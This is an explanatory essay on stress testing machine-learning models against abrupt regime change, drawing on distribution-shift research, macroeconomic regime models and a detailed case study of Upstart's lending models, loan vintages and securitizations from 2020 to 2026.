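# Stress testing learned models against abrupt regime change: what bank practice and the 2022 fintech lending record show

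## How regime change differs from gradual distribution shift

Stress testing means estimating how a system would hold up under conditions far worse than those in its recent record. Banks use it to judge whether they could absorb the loan losses of a deep recession, and since 2009 supervisors have also run their own tests on large banks. Banks also base some of their risk estimates on an average over good and bad years instead of on current conditions. Both practices exist because the years a bank has data on may be a poor guide to the next one.

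Any learned model, meaning a prediction rule that a computer fits to past examples, can forecast well for years while the world changes slowly, then fail within months when the process behind the data changes suddenly. This happened around 2022 to some lenders that picked borrowers with machine learning, and their loans lost more than they had predicted. Developers of advanced AI systems face the same problem, since they can test a system only on conditions they can collect or invent. It is not yet known whether the banks' methods would help these developers, and the answer depends on what exactly changes when conditions change.

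### What can change

Write x for a model's inputs (for a loan: the applicant's income, debts and payment history) and y for the outcome (repaid or defaulted). The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which introduced a set of test tasks for models that work on tables rather than images, separates three forms:

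- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change. A lender starts advertising to students, so its applicants get younger, but an applicant with a given file is as likely to default as before.
- Label shift: the outcome rates p(y) change. More borrowers default.
- Concept shift: the relation p(y | x) changes. The same applicant with the same file now has a different chance of defaulting.

These forms of shift overlap. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines label shift more strictly, as a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays fixed. For example, there are more defaulters, but they look like the defaulters of earlier years. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor, so p(y | x) changes too. According to the TableShift paper, real shifts are almost always a mixture of all three forms in unknown proportions.

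The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome can also appear to change when only a hidden cause has changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the hospital does not record severity and patients become sicker on average, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as it did before. In lending, a household's savings might affect both its credit score and its chance of default, while the lender records only the score. If savings run down across the country, people with the same score default more often. This looks like concept shift to the lender, though someone with the households' bank statements would see that an input had changed. Barboza and colleagues point out that observational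 data alone cannot distinguish the two explanations while the cause stays hidden.

The arrival of a new cause can be treated as a separate case. For example, demand for a product may depend on its price until a government introduces a tax, after which demand depends on the tax as well. A lender whose model omitted borrowers' savings could have collected that information, because savings varied in the old data, but the old data contain nothing about the effect of a tax that did not yet exist.

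### How fast it changes

Researchers who study data streams usually distinguish four patterns of drift, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines by how the old state changes into the new one. Sudden drift happens at one point in time. In gradual drift, the new pattern becomes more common until it predominates. Incremental drift passes through intermediate patterns with no clear boundary, and in recurrent drift an old pattern returns. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives examples from card fraud, where a policy change sets off new tactics overnight, fraudsters adapt their methods over months, and fraud rises each year around Black Friday.

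*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) argues that definitions of abrupt drift tacitly assume a stable period before the change and another after it. Without those periods, a run of small jumps is hard to tell apart from one long drift. From here on, "regime change" means an abrupt, lasting change in the process that generates outcomes, with a stable period on either side, so that relations learned before the change no longer hold. A one-week surge of unusual applicants is not a regime change because it does not last, and neither is a slow weakening of the link between income and repayment over a decade, because it is gradual.

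A model is harder to repair after an abrupt change than during gradual drift. If the relationships it has learned change slowly, its owner can refit it on recent data and keep it roughly accurate, but only if outcomes arrive faster than those relationships change. A lender that predicts default within twelve months has to wait twelve months to check a prediction in full, and it keeps making loans in the meantime. For that lender, even a change that takes six months is abrupt.

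### Regimes in economics

Economists have a formal version of the idea, and recessions are the standard case. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, surveys the models that grew out of his own 1989 work and starts from the simplest one:

y_t = m(s_t) + ε_t

Here y_t is economic growth in quarter t, and s_t is the regime, equal to 1 in an expansion and 2 in a recession. Average growth m is positive in regime 1 and negative in regime 2, and ε_t is ordinary noise. Each quarter the economy stays in its regime or switches, with probabilities that depend only on its current regime.

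Using the official dates of US recessions, Hamilton calculates that growth averaged 4.5% a year in expansions and that 95% of expansion quarters were followed by another. If that figure is right, an expansion lasts twenty quarters on average, and the chance of twenty more quarters without a switch is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A lender that opens during an expansion can therefore quite easily collect five years of data with no recession in them, which allow a good estimate of m(1) but contain no information about m(2).

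A forecaster can't observe the regime s_t directly, so they infer it from growth figures, using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each regime every quarter. The forecast stays close to the expansion average until enough weak figures have come in.

Some people doubt that regimes exist and see a recession as only a run of unusually bad shocks, with the line between "expansion" and "recession" a convenience. Hamilton's reply is partly empirical. When he fits the model to growth data alone, he gets estimates very similar to those based on the official recession dates. The model's recession probabilities, calculated with a one-quarter delay, have also tracked the official dates well in real time. This is decent evidence for recurring regimes in growth, but it gives less reassurance about a regime with no precedent, because the model learns the characteristics of a recession from earlier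 recessions.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) gave a reason why a relation estimated under one policy will generally fail under another. The forecasting models of his day assumed that the economy follows a fixed equation whose parameters analysts can estimate from history. Lucas pointed out that those parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and that a new policy changes what they should expect.

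The famous example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. This produces a dependable trade-off in the data while average inflation is steady. If a government tries to exploit the trade-off by raising inflation permanently, sellers come to expect the higher rate and output does not stay higher. Lucas also considers an investment tax credit. Earlier estimates of its effect on spending had assumed that firms treat the credit as permanent. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculates an effect about 4.5 times as large.

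Lucas's remark about forecasting records matters most for model testing. He granted that the big models forecast the next few quarters well, but he attributed this to constant adjustment, in which forecasters lowered an equation's intercept after it had overpredicted for several quarters. A model with such a record can still be hopelessly wrong about a new policy, and Lucas noted that some policy changes make the parameters jump at once. A learned model that its owner refits every month can build up the same kind of record.

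The evidence on how often Lucas's mechanism operates is mixed. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied the period after October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve changed course to bring inflation down, a policy change that seemed especially likely to break old relations. He found substantial direct effects on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates, but little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. A policy change can therefore break one relation quickly while a related one holds for years.

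### Ranking and calibration

Relations can also break in more than one way, and the difference is worth a lot of money to a lender. The discussion below uses four lending terms. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a stated period, usually one year. Loss given default is the share of a defaulted borrower's balance that the lender never recovers. A vintage is all the loans made in the same period, which analysts follow together as they age. Cumulative net loss is the share of a loan pool's original balance lost so far, after recoveries.

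A model that predicts default should rank borrowers correctly from low to high risk and be calibrated, meaning that the default rates it predicts match the rates that occur. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an expected AUC of 0.5.

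A hypothetical lender has two groups of 1,000 borrowers each. Its model predicts that 5% of group A and 15% of group B will default. Every loan is for $10,000, and the lender loses 60% of the balance on each default.

| | Defaults in A | Defaults in B | Total defaults | Loss on $20 million lent | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As predicted | 50 | 150 | 200 | $1.2 million | 0.64 |
| Every rate doubles | 100 | 300 | 400 | $2.4 million | 0.66 |
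| The order reverses as well | 300 | 100 | 400 | $2.4 million | 0.34 |

When every group's default rate doubles, the model still ranks the groups correctly, and its AUC rises slightly. A team that monitors only ranking would report a healthy model while the lender loses twice what it planned for. This case is close to the pure label shift described earlier, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged. Once somebody notices the problem, the lender can simply double its predictions and charge more or lend less.

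That repair fails when the order reverses too, and so does the usual defensive move of lending only to the applicants the model rates safest. A lender that now lends only to group A has a default rate of 30%, against 20% if it had kept lending to both groups. The total number of defaults would not always reveal the problem, either. If the two groups had swapped their original rates, the pool would have produced exactly the 200 defaults that the model predicted.

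The total loss is the same in the last two rows, though. A buffer, such as bank capital, is capacity held in advance to absorb losses larger than predicted, and one that covers $2.4 million is enough in either case. It works even if no one knows which borrowers will default, provided someone guessed the size of the loss.

### Why common robustness tests mostly sample gradual change

Machine learning researchers have long tested models on unfamiliar data, mainly in three ways, none of which is well suited to detecting a regime change.

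The standard way to test a model is on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data and so contain no shift. Another method is to corrupt the inputs. CIFAR-10-C, a widely used image test, applies 19 artificial distortions, such as fog and random noise, to ordinary photographs. These distortions change the inputs but are designed to preserve the relation between an object and its correct label, so a ship in fog is still labeled a ship.

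Testing on a later slice of time comes closest, because the relation is free to change. But the test covers only the change that happened to occur in that interval. One benchmark trains models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tests them on images from 2016 to 2018, and an airport looks much the same in both periods. Using Hamilton's figure for the US economy, a one-year test that begins in an expansion has about an 81% chance of containing no recession quarter, and if it does contain one, the tester learns about only a single recession.

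Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, the kind of data lenders use, with more than 86,000 model configurations. Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift) were the most prevalent kind, but existing benchmarks had implicitly concentrated on changes in the inputs (covariate shift). Concept shift also seems to be harder for models to handle. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, with TabPFN v2, a neural network for tabular data. Both were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift. The two conditions used different datasets, so part of that difference may come from the tasks themselves.

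### When accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

For a few years, respectable evidence suggested that a model's accuracy on shifted data could be predicted from its accuracy on data like its training data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on the two kinds of data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points fell on a nearly straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 image classifiers tested on new, similar photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images. Accuracy could be much lower on the new data, but the better model generally stayed better. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* later reported a linear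 trend across its 15 tabular tasks, some from finance.

If that pattern held everywhere, nobody would need special tests for sudden change. Improving the model on familiar data would be enough.

Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions. The worst was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a more varied set of models and tracked them through training. They found cases where better performance on familiar data went with worse performance on shifted data, both on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In one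 of those four, models sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the shifted data were simply papers from a later period.

A pattern that predicts the outcome in one setting can mislead a model in another. If cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model gains accuracy by relying on grass, but the more it does so, the worse it recognizes cows at the beach. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy in the two settings negative.

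*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the straight line is partly a product of averaging. The researchers searched shifted test sets for large subsets on which the trend reverses. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models between old and new accuracy was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images it was −0.60. To guard against chance findings, they chose the subsets with one group of models and checked them on another. Neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified images showed a reversal. The result varied a lot by dataset. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear reversal made up only about 6% of the test set.

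Some algorithms estimate a model's accuracy on new data before the true outcomes arrive. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail on datasets where groups differ by a strong misleading correlation, and work much better when the groups lack one. The straight-line relationship between accuracy on old and new data is also least dependable on datasets with such a correlation.

Even where the trend holds, lenders face a further problem, because the trend concerns accuracy, which reveals little about calibration. In the two-group example, a model that labels every borrower a good payer is 90% accurate at first and 80% accurate after either change, whether the rates double or the order reverses. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports a related problem within a single training run. On familiar data, the model's accuracy and confidence improved together. On shifted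 data, the saved version with the best accuracy had one of the worst scores for the probability it gave to the correct answers, and it was among the most confident versions.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable patterns. They show that the straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line, which suggests that these benchmarks do not test for that reliance. For better benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change conditions without a researcher's involvement, but they could list only a few suitable datasets.

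## What happened to AI lending models around 2022

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural intervention of this kind for lenders, and so was the end of the government support that came with it. Within about two years, American borrowers went from unusually likely to repay to unusually likely to default. By then, several companies were using machine learning to decide who got a personal loan. Upstart, a Californian company founded in 2012, left the best public record of what followed.

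Upstart's models estimate each loan applicant's risk for banks and credit unions, which make the loans and pay Upstart fees. According to Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2022, its annual report to the US securities regulator, the models used more than 1,500 variables and had been trained on 44.4 million repayment events. The lenders kept 30% of the loans funded that year, institutional investors such as funds bought 60%, and Upstart held 10%, so most of the money at risk belonged to others.

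### From too few defaults to too many

In the spring of 2020, lenders expected a surge in defaults. The US government then sent payments to most households, raised unemployment benefits and paused federal student loan bills. Lenders offered forbearance, which lets a borrower skip payments for a time without the lender recording them as late. Defaults fell. In answers to investors, Upstart (2022) put its 2020 defaults at about 50% below its model's prediction. Upstart's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*, describes repayments as still better than historical norms in mid-2021.

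Pandemic support ran out in stages during 2021, and defaults on Upstart's loans climbed late that year. The company attributed a large majority of the increase to default rates returning to their pre-stimulus level and to a shift in the riskiness of its borrowers. Prices were also rising quickly. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and annual inflation was still about 6.5% that December. Nearly all the personal loans on Upstart's platform have fixed rates, so higher rates did not raise the payments on existing ones. But borrowers faced higher costs on other debts, such as credit cards, and had less of their pay left after rent and food.

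The good years of 2020 and 2021 could mislead a model in two ways. A lender might retrain the model on data that show many people with weak credit files repaying on time but don't record that the government had sent them money. The model would then learn to predict fewer defaults from similar borrowers. Alternatively, the lender might leave the model alone but scale its predictions down to match recent experience. In both cases, defaults can exceed predictions even without a recession. If a group usually defaults at 10% and stimulus halves that to 5%, a lender that has fully adjusted to the 5% will see twice the defaults it predicted when the stimulus ends.

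Outsiders can't easily tell how far Upstart's models went in this direction, but the company says in its 10-K that it continually adjusts them for certain economic conditions. It also says that most of its data and model development came either from years of sustained growth or from the pandemic, when stimulus affected the economy.

### What 2020 had seemed to prove

Before defaults rose, Upstart had presented the pandemic as a test its model had passed. *One Year Later*, a paper by Upstart executive Keltner, compared the company's loans with an industry benchmark from dv01, a firm that collects data on individual loans. It measured payment impairment, the share of a portfolio's dollar balance that was late or in a hardship program. Before the crisis, impairment was between 6% and 7% for both, although Upstart's borrowers had an average credit score almost 25 points lower. At the peak in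 May 2020, it was nearly 16% across the industry and just over 11% at Upstart. By the end of the year, 93% of Upstart borrowers who had entered a hardship program were paying on time again, compared with 88% for the industry.

Keltner also reported that in May 2020 the impairment rate differed by about 6 percentage points between Upstart's safest and riskiest tiers, but by only about 1 point between the top and bottom credit score bands.

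These are the company's own figures. According to the paper, almost all of Upstart's increase came from borrowers entering its hardship program, and delinquency outside the program barely moved. The company did not classify loans in the program as delinquent, so the May 2020 numbers mostly reflect who asked for relief, not necessarily who would have defaulted without it. Hardship programs also differed between lenders, which may explain part of the gap with the industry. Keltner concluded that the results showed an AI model *can* do better than traditional models in a crisis, but left open whether it would in the next one.

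More independent evidence comes from LendingClub, one of the largest fintech (online, technology-based) lenders in the US personal loan market. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, in *Did fintech loans default more during the Covid-19 pandemic?*, studied its proprietary rating system, which uses machine learning and data beyond the usual credit file. The system distinguished levels of risk that a traditional model missed, and it identified good payers among people whose conventional scores were below prime. It continued to perform well during the pandemic, when borrowers below prime defaulted much less often on LendingClub loans than on traditional consumer loans. The conventional score was still useful, since adding it to a regression with the LendingClub rating improved the fit.

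The working-paper version, *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2023), concludes that a rating system developed in good times can keep working in adverse ones. Conditions were adverse for employment and output, but many borrowers had more money in the bank than before. Because some people lost their jobs and others did not, the pandemic did test whether the ratings still ranked borrowers correctly. It could not test whether the predicted default rates were high enough for a bad year, because stimulus and forbearance kept defaults down.

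Jagtiani and colleagues also found a factor that was correlated with default but not with credit scores, LendingClub's ratings or economic conditions. This looks important in hindsight because if a factor like this became more common among applicants, neither credit scores nor LendingClub's ratings would reflect the change.

### Upstart's account in August 2022

On August 8, 2022, Upstart told investors to expect revenue to fall by 25% from one quarter to the next. The same day, its chief executive defended the company's model in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), writing, "We are confident that our model has never been more accurate." He first compared how well Upstart's risk grades and FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, ranked borrowers by risk, using default rates for almost two million loans made from 2018 to 2021. Borrowers in Upstart's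 safest grade defaulted at 0.7% a year and those in its riskiest at 11.5%, a ratio of about 16. The rate was 3.6% in the highest FICO band and 10.7% in the lowest, a ratio of about 3.

The comparison somewhat favors Upstart because it includes only people who got a loan. An applicant with a FICO score of 620 probably needed stronger evidence elsewhere in the file to be approved than one with a score of 720. This selection narrows the gap in default rates between FICO bands among approved borrowers. Even so, FICO scores helped predict default within the riskiest grade, where borrowers with scores of 639 or below defaulted at a rate of 14.3%, compared with 10.2% for those with scores of 700 or above.

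The table also pools four years, so a model that ranked well until 2020 and worse afterwards could still produce it. But FT Partners' *UPST Company Profile* reports 1.31 million loans for 2021, about two thirds of the total, so the table would hardly look so orderly if the ranking had collapsed completely that year.

Upstart published a target return and a current expected return for each quarterly loan vintage from early 2018 on. Twelve vintages were ahead of target and five were behind. The table below gives the company's figures from 2020 on, using its baseline estimate as of July 2022.

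| Vintage | Target gross return per year | Expected return | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2020 | 7.3% | 11.5% | +4.2 |
| Q2 2020 | 9.3% | 13.5% | +4.2 |
| Q3 2020 | 9.7% | 13.0% | +3.3 |
| Q4 2020 | 9.1% | 11.1% | +2.0 |
| Q1 2021 | 8.4% | 8.2% | −0.2 |
| Q2 2021 | 7.7% | 5.0% | −2.7 |
| Q3 2021 | 7.7% | 3.5% | −4.2 |
| Q4 2021 | 7.5% | 3.3% | −4.2 |
| Q1 2022 | 7.4% | 5.2% | −2.2 |

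All twelve successes came before the five misses, and the seventeen vintages were not independent trials. The loans run for three to seven years, so even those made in 2018 were still being repaid during the stimulus. The record is closer to two observations, one of loans that benefited from government support and one of loans that mostly did not.

Girouard also calculated that an investor who had put the same amount into every vintage could expect 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%. Few investors could have done that, because Upstart made more than four times as many loans in 2021 as in 2020. Equal amounts give the four 2021 vintages less than a quarter of the weight, though they contained about two thirds of all loans made through the end of 2021. Giving two thirds of the weight to the 2021 average (5.0%) and one third to the average of the earlier vintages (11.3%) yields roughly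 7.1%, which is below the target. The exact figure would depend on loan sizes and on how lending was spread within each year.

The targets rose to 9.7% in the third quarter of 2020, when almost everyone was nervous, and had fallen to 7.5% by the end of 2021. Investors therefore had the widest margin for error on loans that turned out very well, and a much thinner one on the later loans that turned out badly.

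Upstart said it had expected defaults to rise, and it may have foreseen the direction. But a lender that foresees the size of a rise prices its loans accordingly, and Upstart itself estimated that loans made in the second half of 2021 would earn less than half their target.

Banks and credit unions fared better, according to Girouard. Every vintage they had kept from 2018 to the end of 2021 was on course to meet or beat its target, and they mostly held the lower-risk grades. If every borrower's default rate had risen by a similar factor, the result would be roughly this split between banks and investors. When default rates double, an additional 0.7% of borrowers default each year in Upstart's safest grade, compared with an additional 11.5% in its riskiest. The August figures are therefore consistent with a model that still ranked borrowers well but predicted too few defaults overall, though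 they cannot prove it.

Upstart's 10-K six months later was more guarded. It warned that the models "have not yet been extensively tested during down-cycle economic conditions" and reported that the vintages institutional investors had bought from 2021 through mid-2022 had underperformed their targets. S&P Global (2022) had already reported in March 2022 that Wedbush Securities analyst David Chiaverini had downgraded Upstart's shares because loans made in 2021 were deteriorating faster than those of the three previous years. He also wrote that the model had yet to be "battle-tested" because there had not been a true recession.

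### What happened to the securitized loans

Rating agencies followed some of Upstart's loans separately because investors had bought them through securitizations. In a securitization, a trust buys a pool of loans with money raised by selling notes to investors, usually in classes. Class A has the first claim on the borrowers' payments, then Class B, then Class C. Several buffers protect noteholders from losses. The pool is worth more than the notes (overcollateralization), a reserve account holds some cash, and the junior classes absorb losses before the senior ones. Borrowers also pay more interest than the notes and expenses cost, and the excess can cover losses.

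The pool with the worst documented result is Upstart Securitization Trust 2022-1. At issue, the rating agency KBRA put the deal's size at $435.48 million and its initial protection at 33.50% for Class A, 21.97% for Class B and 9.50% for Class C. A second agency, DBRS Morningstar, judged that the cash flows would repay investors even under the stress scenarios it used for A and BBB ratings. It expected a cumulative net loss of 14.65%.

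By March 2024 the same agency, now called Morningstar DBRS (2024), had raised that expectation to 33.75%, 2.3 times the original. The pool had already lost 21.11% of its starting balance, and 38.25% of that balance was still outstanding. These figures imply that the agency expected about a third of the remaining balance to be lost as well. The overcollateralization and the reserve account were fully depleted, and Morningstar DBRS downgraded the Class B notes. Losses had also breached a limit that cuts off payments to holders of the trust's residual certificates, who are paid last.

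Results for the 2021 pools were less extreme. Morningstar DBRS found that three of them (2021-3, 2021-4 and 2021-5) were losing more than it had first forecast but still had enough protection to support their ratings. KBRA (2026) announced in April 2026 that every class of notes in 2021-4, which had totaled $671.36 million, had been repaid in full. Its May 2026 notice reported the same for 2021-5, a deal of about $521.5 million. The protection in both deals was large enough to absorb the losses beyond Morningstar DBRS's forecast.

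It is less clear how 2022-1 ended. In August 2025 KBRA (2025) reviewed 16 Upstart transactions and downgraded nothing. Its February 2026 review covered 13 transactions and downgraded a single class of notes, whose holders it expected to lose most of their principal within twelve months. The announcement does not name the class. Given what Morningstar DBRS had found two years earlier, the obvious guess is a junior class of 2022-1, but I found no confirmation in the announcement. Upstart Structured Pass-Through Trust 2022-1A is a separate deal that closed in March 2022. Its Class A notes, worth about $477 million, were repaid in full by May 2025, according to KBRA. Losses on 2022-1 ran far above forecast, two of its buffers were gone by early 2024, and one class lost its original rating, but the final loss to its noteholders, if any, has not been established.

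Later deals carried much more protection. When KBRA (2026) rated a new Upstart securitization in April 2026, initial protection was 66.05% for the top class and 51.80% for Class B. The top class had about twice as much protection as its 2022 counterpart, though the comparison is rough because some of the newer pool's loans are secured by cars and the classes may not match exactly.

### Was machine learning at fault, or the period?

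Upstart responded in August 2022 that the whole industry had gone through the same thing. It cited data from dv01 and the credit bureau TransUnion showing that delinquencies on personal loans, credit cards and car loans had dropped in early 2021, then quickly returned to earlier levels or higher in 2022. Many of those loans came from lenders using conventional scores, so defaults could rise without a machine learning model.

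The 2022-1 pool also shows that the rating agency made the same forecasting mistake as Upstart. Its analysts had access to years of loss data and strong professional reasons to be cautious, but they first forecast a loss of 14.65% and later raised that forecast to more than twice as much.

Yet an industry-wide rise does not rule out a fault in the model. A return to "earlier levels or higher" seems milder than losses of 2.3 times the forecast, although the two cannot be compared directly. TransUnion usually measures the share of borrowers who are at least 60 days late at one moment, which its *Monthly Credit Industry Snapshot* put at 3.91% for unsecured personal loans in December 2023. Cumulative net loss builds up over a pool's whole life. Upstart's pools also held riskier borrowers to begin with.

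The natural next step is to look at similar companies, but each of the obvious candidates differs from Upstart in a way that matters:

- LendingClub bought a bank in 2021 and has since kept a good part of its loans, which gives it a stronger reason to turn down doubtful ones.
- SoFi lends mainly to people with high incomes and high credit scores, whose default rates stay low in absolute terms even after they double.
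- Affirm finances individual purchases, and many of its loans are repaid within months, so it can change its terms before many bad loans build up.
- Pagaya is the closest match, since it also supplies a model to other lenders and relies on investors to fund the loans.

All four use machine learning to some degree, so none of them can serve as a conventional control group either. If SoFi's loans held up better than Upstart's, the reason could be SoFi's customers rather than its model. The pandemic study of LendingClub does not settle the question, because it covers a period when defaults were low.

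Girouard said on Upstart's August 2022 earnings call that no simple like-for-like comparison exists (Upstart, 2022). He proposed judging a lender by comparing its actual returns with the target set when it made the loan. This measure is sensible because it holds each lender to its own forecast. The 2021 vintages returned less than their targets.

A better test would match loans from different lenders by month, credit score, term and interest rate, and compare how far each lender's losses exceeded its predictions. Upstart has published part of such a comparison, an internal study of loans from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. In that study, the rates Upstart offered borrowers with FICO scores below 660 were 4% to 6% lower than dv01's industry benchmark. The lower rates benefited borrowers, as Upstart says, but some of the discount was a mistake, because the period includes the vintages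 that missed their targets, when loans lost more than Upstart had predicted.

Other evidence suggests that Upstart had problems of its own. The company named a shift in its borrowers' risk as one cause of the higher defaults. It had grown quickly, with 338% more loans in 2021 than in 2020, and the new applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways that its 1,500 variables did not record. The 10-K also mentions an increase in fraudulent activity on the platform in the third quarter of 2021, after which the company changed its models. The vintage from that quarter was one of the two furthest below target.

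On balance, conditions in this period explain why defaults rose, and probably much of the forecasting error too. A simple scorecard calibrated to the same two years would also have predicted too few defaults, because the problem was in the data rather than the fitting method. The evidence does not show that machine learning made the error larger. The business built around the model seems more likely to have done so, since it had a short history, grew very fast and concentrated on borrowers with few financial reserves. According to the 10-K, many new customers on the platform have poor, limited or no credit history, and downturns have hit such borrowers disproportionately.

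### Why the funders withdrew

Investors bore most of the losses on the loans, but Upstart suffered when they stopped buying the loans. In March 2022, Chiaverini had called reliance on outside funding the company's biggest risk, and by August some banks and investors had paused or cut back their lending through the platform.

Girouard attributed this to loss aversion. In his account, the company's partners had become far more concerned about possible losses than possible gains, even though the model was well calibrated to current conditions and the opportunities for profit were good. The partners' decision looks more reasonable given that they had bought loans with a target of 7.5%, the company's own baseline was now 3.3%, and they were being asked to trust the company's next forecast.

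Rising interest rates also reduced the value of fixed-rate loans made in 2021, and would have done so even if every borrower had paid on time. By late 2022 investors could earn 4% on government debt, up from almost nothing, so they wanted a higher return from risky personal loans. According to the 10-K, investors cut the prices they would pay for such loans, and Upstart sold some of them at a loss. The filing also reports that only a limited portion of Upstart's funding was committed in advance, which meant that most funders could leave at any time.

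The effect on lending was delayed but large. According to FT Partners, Upstart's loan volume fell only from $11.8 billion in 2021 to $11.2 billion in 2022, because 2022 started strongly. Analysts then forecast $5.4 billion for 2023. Upstart lost $108.7 million in 2022 and cut staff in November and again in January 2023. It funded more loans with its own money and began looking for investors who would commit for several years. Other lenders also pulled back, though less sharply. TransUnion's *Unsecured Personal Lending Industry Insights Report* (2023) shows that personal loan offers sent by mail declined in the second half of 2022 after two years of strong growth.

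In May 2022, shareholders sued Upstart, alleging that it had failed to disclose that its model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates, according to a summary by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The plaintiffs dropped that suit in July, but a related one went ahead in Ohio. The Ohio court dismissed only part of it in September 2023 and certified the shareholders as a class in March 2025. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

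The funders' withdrawal exposed a weakness that no measure of the model's accuracy would have detected. A marketplace that owns few of its loans can survive large model errors as long as its funders stay, but they are most likely to leave just after an error becomes visible. The company then makes fewer loans, so it collects less data about the new conditions when it most needs that data.

### The Upstart Macro Index

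Girouard conceded in August 2022 that it was unrealistic to expect a risk model to predict major economic events or policy changes. Upstart aimed instead to react to them faster than anyone else. In March 2023 it began publishing the measure it uses for this, the Upstart Macro Index (UMI), with values going back to 2017 (Upstart, 2023).

The UMI estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on Upstart's unsecured personal loans, as a multiple of a fixed long-run average. A value of 1.25 means the economy is making defaults 25% higher than that average, and 0.75 means 25% lower.

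Upstart (2026) describes the calculation in outline. Its model predicts, for every month of a loan's life, the chance that the borrower moves from one state to another, for instance from paying on time to being late. This lets the company learn from late payments straight away, when a default would take another three to five months to appear. The model also takes the calendar month as an input, along with the details of the borrower and the loan. Changing only the month while keeping everything else the same then shows how much riskier the same people have become. Simplified, for month t:

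UMI(t) = predicted default rate of a given set of borrowers in month t ÷ their long-run average default rate

Hidden causes are a weak point of this method, because anything that makes all borrowers riskier at the same time, and is missing from the model's variables, ends up in the index. That includes inflation and falling savings, but it could also include a wave of undetected fraud or a new group of applicants who are weaker than their files suggest. Upstart replies that its models consider thousands of variables, enough to control for such changes. Outsiders cannot check this from the published index, and the company has an interest in attributing its losses to the economy. According to Upstart, the index correlates strongly with the national savings rate, inflation and interest rates, which is some evidence that it measures what it is meant to.

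Upstart also revises the values after publishing them. In February 2026, it changed how it dates partial write-offs and recalculated the whole series. Its June 2026 release lowered the April figure from 1.46 to 1.43.

With those reservations, the index indicates that the economy has stayed hard on these borrowers, though it was higher in early 2024 than at any point in the first five months of 2026. Upstart's activity log for February 2026 puts the index at 1.4 to 1.5 for much of 2025 and 1.39 in January 2026. It fell to 1.35 in February, then rose to 1.38 in March, 1.43 in April and 1.49 in May. It was 1.50 in September and 1.53 on November 3, up 2.7% from early October. Unemployment was 4.3% in both January and May 2026, so mass unemployment does not explain the strain on these borrowers.

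Upstart builds the recent UMI trend into its predictions, and therefore into its interest rates and approvals, so current loans can still meet their targets when the index is high. The risk to investors is that the index rises after a loan is made. If the model priced a loan for the February 2026 UMI of 1.35 and the index stayed at 1.53, defaults would run about 13% above the prediction, less any safety margin the company had added. A much larger rise hurt investors in the 2021 vintages.

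The long-run average is the least certain part of the index because the published values start only in 2017. They cover several years of steady growth, a pandemic with exceptional support, and then a long stretch well above 1. A lender that treats 1.0 as a normal year has to decide how many years at 1.4 or 1.5 would justify revising that average.

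## How through-the-cycle calibration works

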